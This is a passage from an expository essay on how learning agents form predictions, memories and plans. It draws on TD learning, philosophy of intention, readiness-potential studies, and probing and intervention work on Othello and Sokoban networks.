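and the general value function v(s) is the average of this total when the agent starts in state s and follows π.

Agents usually learn these functions by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate after every step without waiting for the full total. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the error in its estimate is

δ = C(t+1) + γ(t+1) v(s′) − v(s).

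If φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and the estimate is v(s) = w · φ(s), the agent changes its weights by

w ← w + α δ φ(s),

where α is the learning rate. If every state has its own weight, this simply adds αδ to the estimate for the state the agent has just left.

Suppose that a robot is to predict how soon it will hit a wall if it keeps going forward. The policy is to go forward. The cumulant is 1 on every step, so the total counts steps, and the discount is 1 until the touch sensor comes on, when it becomes 0 and ends the count. The robot starts three steps from the wall, with all its estimates at 0 and α = 0.5. On the first run, each step has an error of 1, so each estimate rises to 0.5. On later runs, the estimates change as follows:

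| Estimates after | 3 steps away | 2 steps away | 1 step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 runs | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 runs | 2.93 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The estimate next to the wall settles first, and the others settle in turn. The robot never needs a label for the touch sensor, though in this example a designer chose the question. A different policy would produce a different question about the same sensor, such as how soon the robot would hit something if it turned left first.

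Predictions let an agent detect some of its own errors, which it could not do with only a record of the past. But the error δ does not always show that an estimate needs correcting. If the wall is three steps away on half of the runs and five on the other half, and the robot can't tell which, its best estimate is the average, four, which is off by one step on every run.

Predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, go further by making predictions the agent's whole state. They use tests, which are sequences of actions and observations such as "turn left, then receive a reward". The state is a list of the probabilities that certain tests would succeed if the agent carried them out now. The list must be rich enough to determine the probability of every other test. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates the probability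 of a test q by

P(q | h, a, o) = P(a, o, then q | h) / P(a, o | h),

where h is its history and each probability on the right assumes that the agent takes the actions in the test.

For the lamp robot in the dark, one test is enough. The probability that a left turn would earn a reward is 1 after a red lamp and 0 after a green one, so this number could replace the memory bit. The robot would still have to set the number while the lamp was lit and store it physically. But the number is defined only in terms of an action and its result, even though its value depends on the lamp's colour.

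### "The same wall as before"

Kearney and Oxton argue that predictions alone do not provide general concepts. They base their argument on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who divided meaning-making into three parts. They call these parts sensation, perception and generality. At a campsite, the smell of smoke is a sensation, and the learned connection between smoke and fire belongs to perception. Deciding that this smoke comes from a campfire rather than a forest fire requires generality, because it applies a general concept to a particular case.

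A general value function has the first two parts. The agent receives observations, and its estimates relate them to its actions and to the signal it predicts. But each estimate averages over all the agent's experiences of a state instead of keeping them separate. The robot can therefore predict that it is about to hit a wall, but it cannot identify the wall as the one it hit 10 and 100 steps ago.

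Kearney and Oxton think the problem lies in how predictive systems organise what they learn, and better learning algorithms would not solve it. They suggest using predictions to build a model of the environment that would relate each state to every state that could follow it under different actions. An agent with such a model could compare situations.

In their example, the agent must group different experiences together to recognise something as a wall, and keep similar experiences apart to recognise it as the same wall. If two walls produce identical readings, an agent cannot tell them apart if its model's states are just those readings, or if it relies on a single prediction. The suggested remedy therefore works only if the model's states contain more than the current readings, and one way to add more is to use more predictions. Two walls that look alike may differ in what the robot would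 run into if it turned left and drove ten steps, and a predictive state representation could include that test.

Pierce and Kuipers's program offers some evidence that a model can help an agent recognise places. It named each set of readings, or view, at which one of its driving behaviours ended, and recorded which behaviour led from one view to another. After a trip around the room, it recognised a view it had already named. Pierce and Kuipers suggest also using the views from nearby places to distinguish places that look the same. However, the designers set how similar two sets of readings must be to count as one view. The method also identifies a place by its position among other places, which would not work for a chair that someone had moved. Modayil and Kuipers (2007) studied how a robot that also began with uninterpreted experience could learn about objects, and argued that such learning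 is more than an extension of map-building.

Kearney and Oxton's remedy is therefore plausible for places, but they did not build a system to test it. Their conclusion that predictions have no meaning on their own also depends on accepting Peirce's three-part account. They acknowledge that other accounts do not require generality. On Shea's account, for example, the robot's estimate could be about an approaching collision if the robot used it to avoid one, even if the robot could not tell one wall from another.

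### Passing a prediction on

One learner's predictions can also guide another learner. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) studied this with a game in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*. In the simpler version, a player moves along a row of seven positions, with a sunbeam in the middle and shelter at both ends. The player gathers heat in the sunbeam and earns a point each time it collects enough. Occasionally a cold wind blows, and a player outside the shelter loses all its heat. Each shelter is three steps from the sunbeam, so the player has to leave before the wind starts.

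A second learner predicts the wind and sends the player a single bit. One of its predictions is a countdown like the one in the wall example, and the bit comes on when the estimate falls to a fixed threshold. The other is a sum of future wind, with a cumulant of 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise, and a discount of 0.9. If a two-step gust starts every ten steps, the correct value rises from about 1.4 eight steps before a gust to 2.9 one step before. The bit comes on when the estimate rises past a threshold. Pilarski and colleagues call this Pavlovian signalling, after Pavlov's dogs, which learned to predict food but responded to the prediction with a fixed reflex. They note that the two learners could be parts of a single agent.

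How well the second learner predicted depended on how it kept track of time. A counter that restarted after each gust worked well whether the gusts came at fixed or varying intervals. One that restarted on a fixed schedule worked equally well with regular gusts but was useless when the intervals varied. Without a counter, the learner could sense only whether the wind was blowing. As the next gust approached, its countdown rose and its other prediction fell, when each should have done the opposite. Pilarski and colleagues explain that these estimates were traces of past wind. A state defined as a prediction about the next gust can therefore turn out, after training, to be a record of the last one.

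Pilarski and colleagues also tested artificial players that learned from reward and people who played the game in virtual reality. They report that Pavlovian signalling was quick to learn and that signals based on too coarse a sense of time affected people and artificial players differently. They see the method as a bridge between signals that engineers design and communication that both sides learn.

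At first the bit means nothing to the player, which has to learn what to do when the bit comes on. As in Barrett and Skyrms's cue-reading game, only the player adapts, since its rewards don't affect the second learner's predictions or the countdown threshold. The bit is therefore closer to a cue than to a signal, although engineers designed it for the player to use. If the player slowed down and needed six steps' warning instead of three, it would keep getting caught in the wind until someone raised the threshold, unless its rewards could adjust the threshold.

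## How a plan comes to announce an action

A plan state helps to cause the action it precedes, whereas the bit that signaled the coming wind to Pilarski and colleagues' player did not cause the wind. In the trained lamp robot, the memory bit predicts the turn as well as the plan bit does, so correlation with action onset, the moment a motor output begins, can't be what makes a state an intention.

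Many things besides plans come before actions. The robot's motors may hum before its wheels move, and a sprinter's heart may speed up before the starting gun. An account of plan states has to distinguish the plan from the hum, from the memory it is based on, and from the current in the motors.

### Testing for a plan

One test is to set the state and see what the robot does. If an engineer sets the plan bit to "left", the robot turns left whatever colour the lamp showed, whereas playing a recording of the hum changes nothing. Researchers do something similar with artificial networks when they overwrite a pattern of activity and watch the behaviour. Setting the memory bit also changes the turn, because the plan bit depends on it. To separate the two, the engineer can set the memory bit to "left" and the plan bit to "right". The robot then turns right, which shows that the memory bit affects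 the turn only through the plan bit. However, this test can't single out intentions, because setting the current in the motors would override the plan bit in the same way, and few people would call that current an intention.

Another test is to change the goal. Suppose that a tone sounds after the lamp has gone dark. A high tone means that the usual rule applies, and a low tone means that only the opposite turn will earn the reward. The two tones are equally likely. The robot has to set its memory bit before the tone, so the bit can only record the lamp, while the plan bit must now depend on both the lamp and the tone. Once the robot has learned the task, the two bits come apart:

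| | Information about the lamp | Information about the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Plan bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The motor current would have the same figures as the plan bit, but the engineer can separate the two by holding the wheels to block the action. If the current is just a pulse of fixed length, it stops and nothing more happens. An intention normally persists when something blocks it. For example, someone who finds the front door locked looks for a key or tries the back door. The lamp robot's plan bit doesn't persist in this way, because no part of the robot checks whether it has turned. The engineer could add a compass and let the plan bit keep the motors running until the compass showed a quarter turn. If someone then held the robot's wheels for a few seconds and let go, it would finish turning.

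Human intentions span different lengths of time. Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*, use a standard division into distal intentions about the future, proximal intentions about what to do now, and motor intentions that govern the details of a movement. Distal intentions include a commitment, which makes them hard to dislodge. Without it, a person who loved cheesesteaks would give up training for a triathlon whenever they were hungry. This commitment complicates the test of changing the goal, because an experimenter who mistook hunger for a new goal would wrongly conclude that the athlete's intention had failed to respond.

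### The shopper and the detective

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) contains the classic illustration of what blocking an action brings out. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought, whereas the detective's is in what he wrote. Crossing out "butter" on the shopping list would not correct the man's mistake.

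This is the difference in direction of fit that Searle used in his argument against the thermostat. He also sorted mental states by it, giving perceptions, memories and beliefs a mind-to-world direction, like the detective's list, and desires and intentions a world-to-mind direction, like the shopper's. He added that an action satisfies an intention only if the intention causes it. If someone pushes the robot round to the left while its plan bit is set to "left", the robot ends up facing the planned direction, but it has not carried out its plan. The robot with a compass would still stop its motors, because it checks only its heading.

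Anscombe's example relies on people who know what each list is for, but in 1987 the philosopher Michael Smith proposed a version that does not. A belief tends to disappear when the agent perceives that things are otherwise, whereas a desire tends to persist and move the agent to change things. The compass robot's plan bit follows the desire pattern. If it calls for a left turn while the compass shows that the robot has not turned, the bit stays the same and the motors run. If the robot also stores an estimate of its heading, that estimate follows the belief pattern, because the same compass reading changes it.

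People don't always follow these patterns. A stubborn person keeps a belief despite the evidence, and someone who gives up at a locked door did intend to get in. Smith's proposal describes what tends to change, but direction of fit concerns what ought to change. For an agent that learns, an account based on functions can explain this "ought". If learning kept the plan bit's connection to the motors because that connection turned the robot to the rewarded heading, a robot that stalls halfway has failed to do what the connection is for. But even a thermostat shows the patterns Smith describes, since its thermometer reading follows the room temperature and its dial setting stays put while the heating runs. Anyone who agrees with Searle that a thermostat believes nothing will require more than these patterns before calling a state an intention.

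### Learning an action from its effects

These tests don't explain how a state becomes a plan. One explanation is the urn rule, in which reward strengthens whatever connections led to the right turn. A plan bit trained this way triggers a turn but isn't connected to what the turn achieves. Ideomotor theory, a nineteenth-century theory made famous largely by William James, adds that connection. An agent first moves without knowing what will follow and learns to associate each movement with its effects. Later, anticipating an effect activates the movement.

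A very simple learning rule could produce such an association. Let m be the activity of a motor unit, e the activity of a unit that responds to the effect, and w the strength of the link between them. Each time the agent moves,

change in w = η × m × e,

where η is a small constant. The rule treats m and e alike, so the link it builds can work in both directions. After enough left turns, activating the unit for "the view slides to the right" would start a left turn. This would give a plan state what Harnad's scheme could not, a sensory pattern of its own, which comes from the action's result.

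Elsner and Hommel (2001), in *Effect anticipation and action control*, tested the theory in four experiments. Participants first pressed a left or a right key 200 times, choosing freely. One key always produced a low tone and the other a high tone. The tones then became the stimuli. In the first experiment, participants responded better when they had to answer each tone with the key that had produced it than when they had to use the other key. In the other three experiments, they could choose either key, and they tended to choose the one that had produced the tone.

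The tendency is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding* repeats one of the free-choice experiments with 110 participants. On half of the test trials, a bell signalled that they should not press anything, which discouraged them from deciding in advance. Participants chose the key that had earlier produced the tone 57.54% of the time. The effect size (the average departure from 50% divided by the spread among participants) was 0.49, compared with 0.94 in the original experiment. Choices that matched the earlier pairing were about as fast as the others (671 and 675 milliseconds). Individual rates ranged from 25% to 99%, and seven participants were above 90%, perhaps because they followed a deliberate strategy. Without such extreme cases, the average was 54.70%.

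Hearing a doorbell does not make people press doorbells, so perceiving an effect cannot be enough to start the action that causes it. In *Ideomotor Action*, Sun, Custers and colleagues (2020) found that participants showed the bias when they chose freely, but there was no convincing effect when the task dictated which key to press. They conclude that people pick up the relation between action and outcome spontaneously, but that its influence on what they do may not be fully automatic.

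A more damaging objection comes from Cox and Hasselman (2013), who argue in *The Case of Watson vs. James* that people in these experiments learn to treat the tone as an ordinary stimulus for releasing the key, because it follows the press and comes just before the release. In their version of an earlier experiment by Hommel, a letter indicated which key to press and a tone accompanied it. When the tone was the one paired with the other key, participants took about 14 or 15 milliseconds longer to press, and they also held the key down about that much longer. No tone had ever followed a release, so a link from movements to their effects could not explain the longer hold. When Cox and Hasselman removed the release from the task, the advantage of matching tones disappeared.

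An experiment by Wilfried Kunde is harder to explain this way. *Is there hierarchical generalization in response-effect learning?* (Eichfelder, Franz and Janczyk, 2022) describes how participants responded to a patch of colour by pressing one of four keys in a row, each of which lit up one of four boxes on a screen. They responded faster and more accurately when each key lit the box in the corresponding position than when it lit a different one. Since the box lit up only after the press, the expectation of the light must have affected the response. This is good evidence that people anticipate effects while they select an action, though it doesn't show that the anticipation triggers the action.

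What people learn in the two-stage experiments may also be narrow. Eichfelder and colleagues had half of their 100 participants produce the words "furniture" and "animals" by pressing keys, while the other half produced "chair" and "cat". All then saw "furniture" and "animals" as stimuli. Only the group that had produced those words showed evidence of a bias. Eichfelder and colleagues suggest that such biases may come from a rule that participants quickly infer, such as "the left key makes chairs", rather than a gradually strengthened link. In that case the experiments would show people using knowledge of what their actions do, which ideomotor theory was supposed to explain.

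### Copies of motor commands

Effects matter during a movement as well as before it. When the lamp robot turns left by 30°, the view from a camera on its front slides 30° to the right, exactly as it would if the room had turned. One way to tell the two apart is to send a copy of the motor command to the part of the system that processes vision, use the copy to predict the change, and subtract:

unexplained change = observed change − predicted change.

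When the robot turns itself by 30°, subtracting the predicted turn from the observed turn gives 30 − 30 = 0. If somebody else turns the robot, there is no command and therefore no prediction, so the whole 30° remains.

In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt argued for such a copy, usually called an efference copy, based partly on an experiment with a fly. A fly turns with the stripes when a striped drum rotates around it, but this reflex doesn't pull it back when it turns by itself. To test whether the fly simply ignores what it sees while moving, they twisted its head upside down and fixed it there, which reversed the direction of everything it saw. A fly that ignored vision during movement would have walked about normally, but this one turned in circles. The copy explains the circling. Because the observed change now has the wrong sign, the subtraction gives −30 − 30 = −60, which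 looks like a rapid movement of the surroundings and makes the fly turn further.

The copy reliably precedes the effects of an action and identifies which action is coming, but it isn't a plan. If an engineer fed a false copy into the robot's visual system, the robot would misjudge what it saw, but its wheels wouldn't move. In people, too, touches and sounds often seem weaker when the person's own movement causes them, which fits the idea of subtraction. But according to *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, most demonstrations of this weakening could have less specific causes, such as attention to controlling the movement.

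A plan can also interfere with perception before any movement begins. People who have prepared a left key press are slightly worse at identifying an arrow that points left than one that points right. The effect size was 0.61 in the original study and only 0.16 in the replication. The usual explanation is that planning the key press and seeing the arrow require the same internal code for "left", which is already in use for the plan. On that view, the same code can be part of both a plan and a perception, so its direction of fit must come from the processes that use it, not from the code itself or what it correlates with.

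### Ending an action

Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, built those processes into a neural model. It controls a simulated vehicle with an arm, which collects paint from tall buckets and applies it to small cubes that serve as canvases. The result depends on both the paint and the colour of the canvas, according to fixed rules that the robot has to learn. Tekülve and Schöner organise the model by six kinds of mental state from Searle:

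| Kind of state | Direction of fit | Example in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Mind to world | Activity for the object the robot is attending to |
| Memory | Mind to world | A trace of an object's place, colour and height |
| Belief | Mind to world | A unit linking paint, canvas and resulting colour |
| Desire | World to mind | A colour that some canvas should have |
| Prior intention | World to mind | Collect paint, then apply it |
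| Intention-in-action | World to mind | Drive to the yellow bucket |

An intention has to last as long as its action, even if other inputs compete with it, and then it has to stop. The model achieves this with units that excite themselves. For a single unit with activation u, the equation is

τ × (rate of change of u) = −u + h + s + w σ(u).

Here τ sets the speed, h is a negative resting level, s is the input from elsewhere, and w is the strength of the self-excitation. The function σ is close to 0 when u is below zero and close to 1 when u is above it. If h = −5 and w = 6, the unit rests at −5 without input, and an input of more than 5 switches it on. If the input then stops, the unit stays on at about −5 + 6 = 1 until an inhibitory input stronger than 1 switches it off. With w = 4, it would stay on only while it received an input of more than 1. Some of the model's smaller intentions similarly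 need support from a larger one and end when the larger one ends.

Tekülve and Schöner's model pairs each intention with a condition of satisfaction. This condition receives a prediction of the desired result from the intention, and input about the current situation from the senses or other parts of the model. When the two match, the condition becomes active and inhibits the intention. The condition then loses its own input and switches off too, so the model can begin the next step.

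In one simulation, the robot needs yellow paint. It has memory traces of a purple bucket, a purple canvas, a yellow canvas and a yellow bucket. Cues for "yellow" and "tall" together retrieve the memory of the yellow bucket. The intention to drive was on hold until a location was recalled, so the successful recall releases it and the vehicle sets off. The intention stays active until the vehicle's position matches the target.

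A separate signal, the condition of dissatisfaction, indicates failure. After collecting the paint, the robot tries to recall a canvas of the colour it needs, but it has never seen one. The failure signal ends the attempt, and the robot starts to explore. It finds an object of the right colour, but the object is a bucket, so the signal comes on again. The robot keeps searching until it finds a suitable canvas and paints it. The lamp robot lacked this behaviour when someone held its wheels.

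The model also gives direction of fit a physical form. The activity that represents a perceived object arises from a match with the sensory input, so the model doesn't need to represent that match separately. An intention must exist before its match does, so the model has to represent the two separately. A recalled location is still a memory, but by this standard the act of recalling it counts as carrying out an intention, because it brings about a new state in the robot even though nothing moves.

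However, the signal depends only on the match. If someone carried the vehicle to the yellow bucket, the intention to drive there would apparently end just as it does after a successful drive, though by Searle's standard it would not have been satisfied. A copy of the motor command could help distinguish the two cases. The robot learns its beliefs about colour, but Tekülve and Schöner wired the intentions and their partners by hand, and they describe the desire as having only trivial dynamics. Their model therefore shows how a plan state could work, but not how an agent could acquire one.

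### The readiness potential

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow negative voltage, called the readiness potential, builds up over the motor areas of the brain before people make a voluntary movement. For decades it looked like a plan, and it shows how easily an experimenter can misread such a signal. The readiness potential is too small to see clearly in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings by the onset of movement and average the voltage at each moment before it.

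Benjamin Libet and his colleagues measured the readiness potential in a 1983 experiment. Participants flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while watching a spot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They then reported where the spot was when they first felt the urge to move. For movements that people said they had not planned ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles became active, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain starts preparing an action about 350 milliseconds before the person is aware of wanting to act.

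Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation in 2012. In their model, a level of activity x drifts at random, with a weak constant push I from the instruction to move at some point and a leak k that pulls the level back:

change in x = (I − kx) × dt + random noise.

The person moves when x reaches a threshold θ. Without the threshold, x would vary around an average of μ = I/k. If we collect all the moments when such a drifting level stands at θ and look back by a time t, its average value is

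μ + (θ − μ) × e^(−kt).

With μ = 0, θ = 1 and k = 1 per second, this gives:

| Seconds before reaching the threshold | Average level |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |

The average climbs smoothly towards the threshold because we selected only the stretches that ended there, so the climb need not mean that something was preparing the movement. Someone who saw the level at 0.37 should have expected it to fall back towards 0. If we count only the first time that the level reaches the threshold, the averages are somewhat lower but still climb. On this account, the decision to move comes when x crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and not far from the time that Libet's participants reported.

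Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people who were waiting to move. The people had to press a button as soon as they heard a click, which came at unpredictable times. When they responded fastest, the voltage had already been drifting negative before the click. They couldn't have been preparing for the click, so they seem to have responded quickly because their activity happened to be near the threshold.

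Later work suggests that random drift doesn't fully explain the potential. In 2018 Nima Khalighinejad and colleagues compared movements that people timed themselves with movements made on instruction. Recordings became more alike from trial to trial before the self-timed movements, which points to some consistent process. The drift model could reproduce this only if its noise decreased before the movement. In 2020 Eoin Travers and colleagues, including Schurger, searched recordings for patterns like the potential at other times. They found many, but these were just as common when people were not allowed to move, and those with the right shape over time tended to have the wrong distribution over the scalp. The team judged these patterns to be false positives and concluded that the potential may be a specific precursor of voluntary action after all.

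Even a brain signal that specifically precedes an action does not necessarily commit a person to it. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues trained a computer to detect the readiness potential in real time and turn on a stop signal when it predicted a movement. People could still cancel the movement if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds beforehand. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose which of two charities would receive money. The potential appeared before choices that made no difference but was absent or much weaker before choices that did, which makes it a poor candidate for a general mark of intention.

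Schurger's drifting level, x, would pass the test of setting the state, since pushing x upwards would bring the movement sooner. But the values x has a second or two before a movement have no fixed connection with moving. To discover this, an experimenter has to start from the state and see what follows. Suppose that a pattern precedes 90 of 100 movements but also occurs 810 times with no movement after it. The pattern is present before 90% of movements, but a movement follows only 90 of its 900 occurrences, or 10%. By contrast, a left turn follows every time the trained lamp robot's plan bit takes its "left" value.

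### The rower's call

Between people, an announcement and the action it announces can be just as hard to separate. Godfrey-Smith compares two ways of keeping a boat's crew in time. In one, a cox who doesn't row calls the strokes. The cox has no private knowledge to pass on, and it doesn't matter when the crew rows as long as they row together. Lewis's model doesn't fit this case because the calls don't track any state of the world.

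Suppose one of the rowers calls the strokes. He may know when he is about to row, while the others don't. We can then apply Lewis's model by treating his intention as the state of the world and his call as a report of it. But Godfrey-Smith adds in a footnote that the call may instead prompt the caller's own stroke. In that case, he had no earlier intention to row at that moment, and he responds to his own voice as the others do.

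A rower's call could correlate perfectly with his stroke whether it reports the stroke or triggers it. To tell which, one could gag him and see whether he still rows on time, and play a recording of his call and see whether he rows to it. If he rows on time while gagged and ignores the recording, the call was a report. If he misses his stroke while gagged but rows to the recording, it was a trigger. For real rowers, the call might be a little of both, since calling out a rhythm can help a person keep it.

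The rest of the crew can't tell the difference and doesn't need to. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish signals that coordinate an act with a state of the world from signals that coordinate one agent's act with another's. In the second kind, the sender may decide what to do and then signal it, and the payoff depends on how the two acts combine. Godfrey-Smith worries that treating the caller's intention as just another state hides what the rower has in common with the cox, whose calls do the same job for the crew.

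The lamp robot's plan bit triggers the turn, but other parts of the robot could read it too. Suppose the robot learns to swing its camera just before it turns, using the plan bit to choose the direction. The wheels and the camera then both respond to the same bit. If the bit is set for a left turn and someone cuts the wire to the wheels, the camera will still swing left, even though the robot won't turn.

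## Records and plans found inside trained networks

The lamp robot's designer knows where its memory bit and plan bit are, but nobody chose where a large trained network stores its records and plans, and the same thousands of units may hold many of them at once. Researchers look for them by training probes to read a variable, such as the position of a game piece, from the network's activity. They also change that activity to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

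### What a probe can add

Most probes are linear. If g is a list of unit activities, the probe gives each possible answer k a score,

score(k) = wₖ · g,

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights wₖ to fit examples that the researcher has labelled.

A powerful enough probe, like the look-up table that matched a waterfall to the lamp, may itself contain what its user claims to have found in the network. Take the version of the lamp task in which a low tone reverses the correct turn. Suppose that one unit in a network holds the lamp's colour, another holds the tone, and the network never combines them. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule from labelled examples and read the correct turn from these two units every time, although the network has no plan. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations of colour and tone right. If a linear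 probe succeeds, it is therefore better evidence that the network has combined the two, though in a large network even random connections may combine them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these categories only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

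| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learns random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

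Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's codes for single words. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. The layers differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained layer and 31.4 for the trained one. This suggests that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

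Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one, so it seemed the least selective of the probes compared, though a different test had suggested the opposite. Selectivity therefore helps compare probes but does not prove that a network represents something.

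Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as a baseline for probes. Some researchers now design controls to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether activity copied from a model's written reasoning will help it recover an answer. Activity from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than this control, so they must have detected more than position.

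### Changing the activity

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is there. The warm casing of the lamp robot would pass the same test. To find out whether a network uses the information, a researcher can add the probe's weights for some answer to the activity:

g → g + wₖ.

Adding wₖ to the network's activations raises the probe's score for label k by wₖ · wₖ, so the probe may predict a different label even if the network's behavior stays the same. If the behavior also changes in the way the label predicts, the network probably uses the information the probe reads.

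*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that an outside analyst normally chooses and interprets these interventions. But the label the analyst chooses does not determine what the network does next.

### A board the network never saw

The best-known record researchers have found with these methods is a board position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board.

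A probe with a hidden layer could decode the contents of each square from the network's activity with high accuracy, though linear probes did poorly. When the researchers edited the activity to match a different position, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a listener who hears the moves of a game, calls out legal replies, and turns out to have laid out the position with two kinds of seeds. The seeds could be a by-product, but if moving one changed the next call, that would show the listener was using them.

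Later work showed that the linear probes had failed because the researchers had labelled the squares "black", "white" and "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine the network's encoding with whose turn it is, just as a probe in the lamp task would have to combine the lamp with the tone. The original probe could do this in its hidden layer, so the probe itself computed part of the distinction between black and white.

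With the new labels, a linear probe could recover the board state. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple linear edit was then enough to change the predicted moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network. Because one layer can do little computation, comparing the results with those from an untrained network is important, as *Emergent Linear Representations* does.

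The way the network encodes the board also suits its task. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so swapping the two colours throughout would make no difference. Training rewarded only correct predictions, and the record of the board that emerged distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, as those predictions require.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing agent

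Finding a plan requires a network that acts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward over 250 million steps. In this game, a player on a small grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves, but they gave it a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The agent updates this memory three times before every move.

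Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the level. Each probe received the 32 numbers for one square and had 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It did far better than a similar probe that received the board instead. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares helped only slightly, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan at the square concerned.

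When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plan the probes decoded came to match its later moves more closely. In the researchers' examples, routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent abandons routes that turn out to be blocked. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans as well as forming them.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes and 200 in which a box did. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the interventions with random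 weights of similar size:

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between sets. Compared with this baseline, the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is less impressive than it first appears. The other results are strong evidence that the agent uses the plan. The intervention specified only the start of the long route and the squares to avoid, and the agent worked out the remaining moves itself.

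Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined another agent with the same design and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The agent's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. Fifty-nine of them are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in particular directions. When the researchers erased what these 59 had stored from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels erased, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

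Taufeeque and colleagues also explain how the plan forms. Learned connections extend a route by one square at a time from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when the researchers strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found similar connections in four other networks they trained separately.

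The plan can hold two moves for the same square. If two boxes have to cross a square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second box's direction in advance, and a short-term channel takes over storing it once the first box has moved.

Eight of the channels outside the plan represent only the agent's next move. Changing them made the agent take a different move about 99% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the channels that hold the boxes' routes. These eight have more control over the next move, but they don't count as a plan because, like the current in the lamp robot's motors, they predict only the next action. Some of the route channels predict moves more than ten steps ahead.

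### States that a probe can read but the agent doesn't follow

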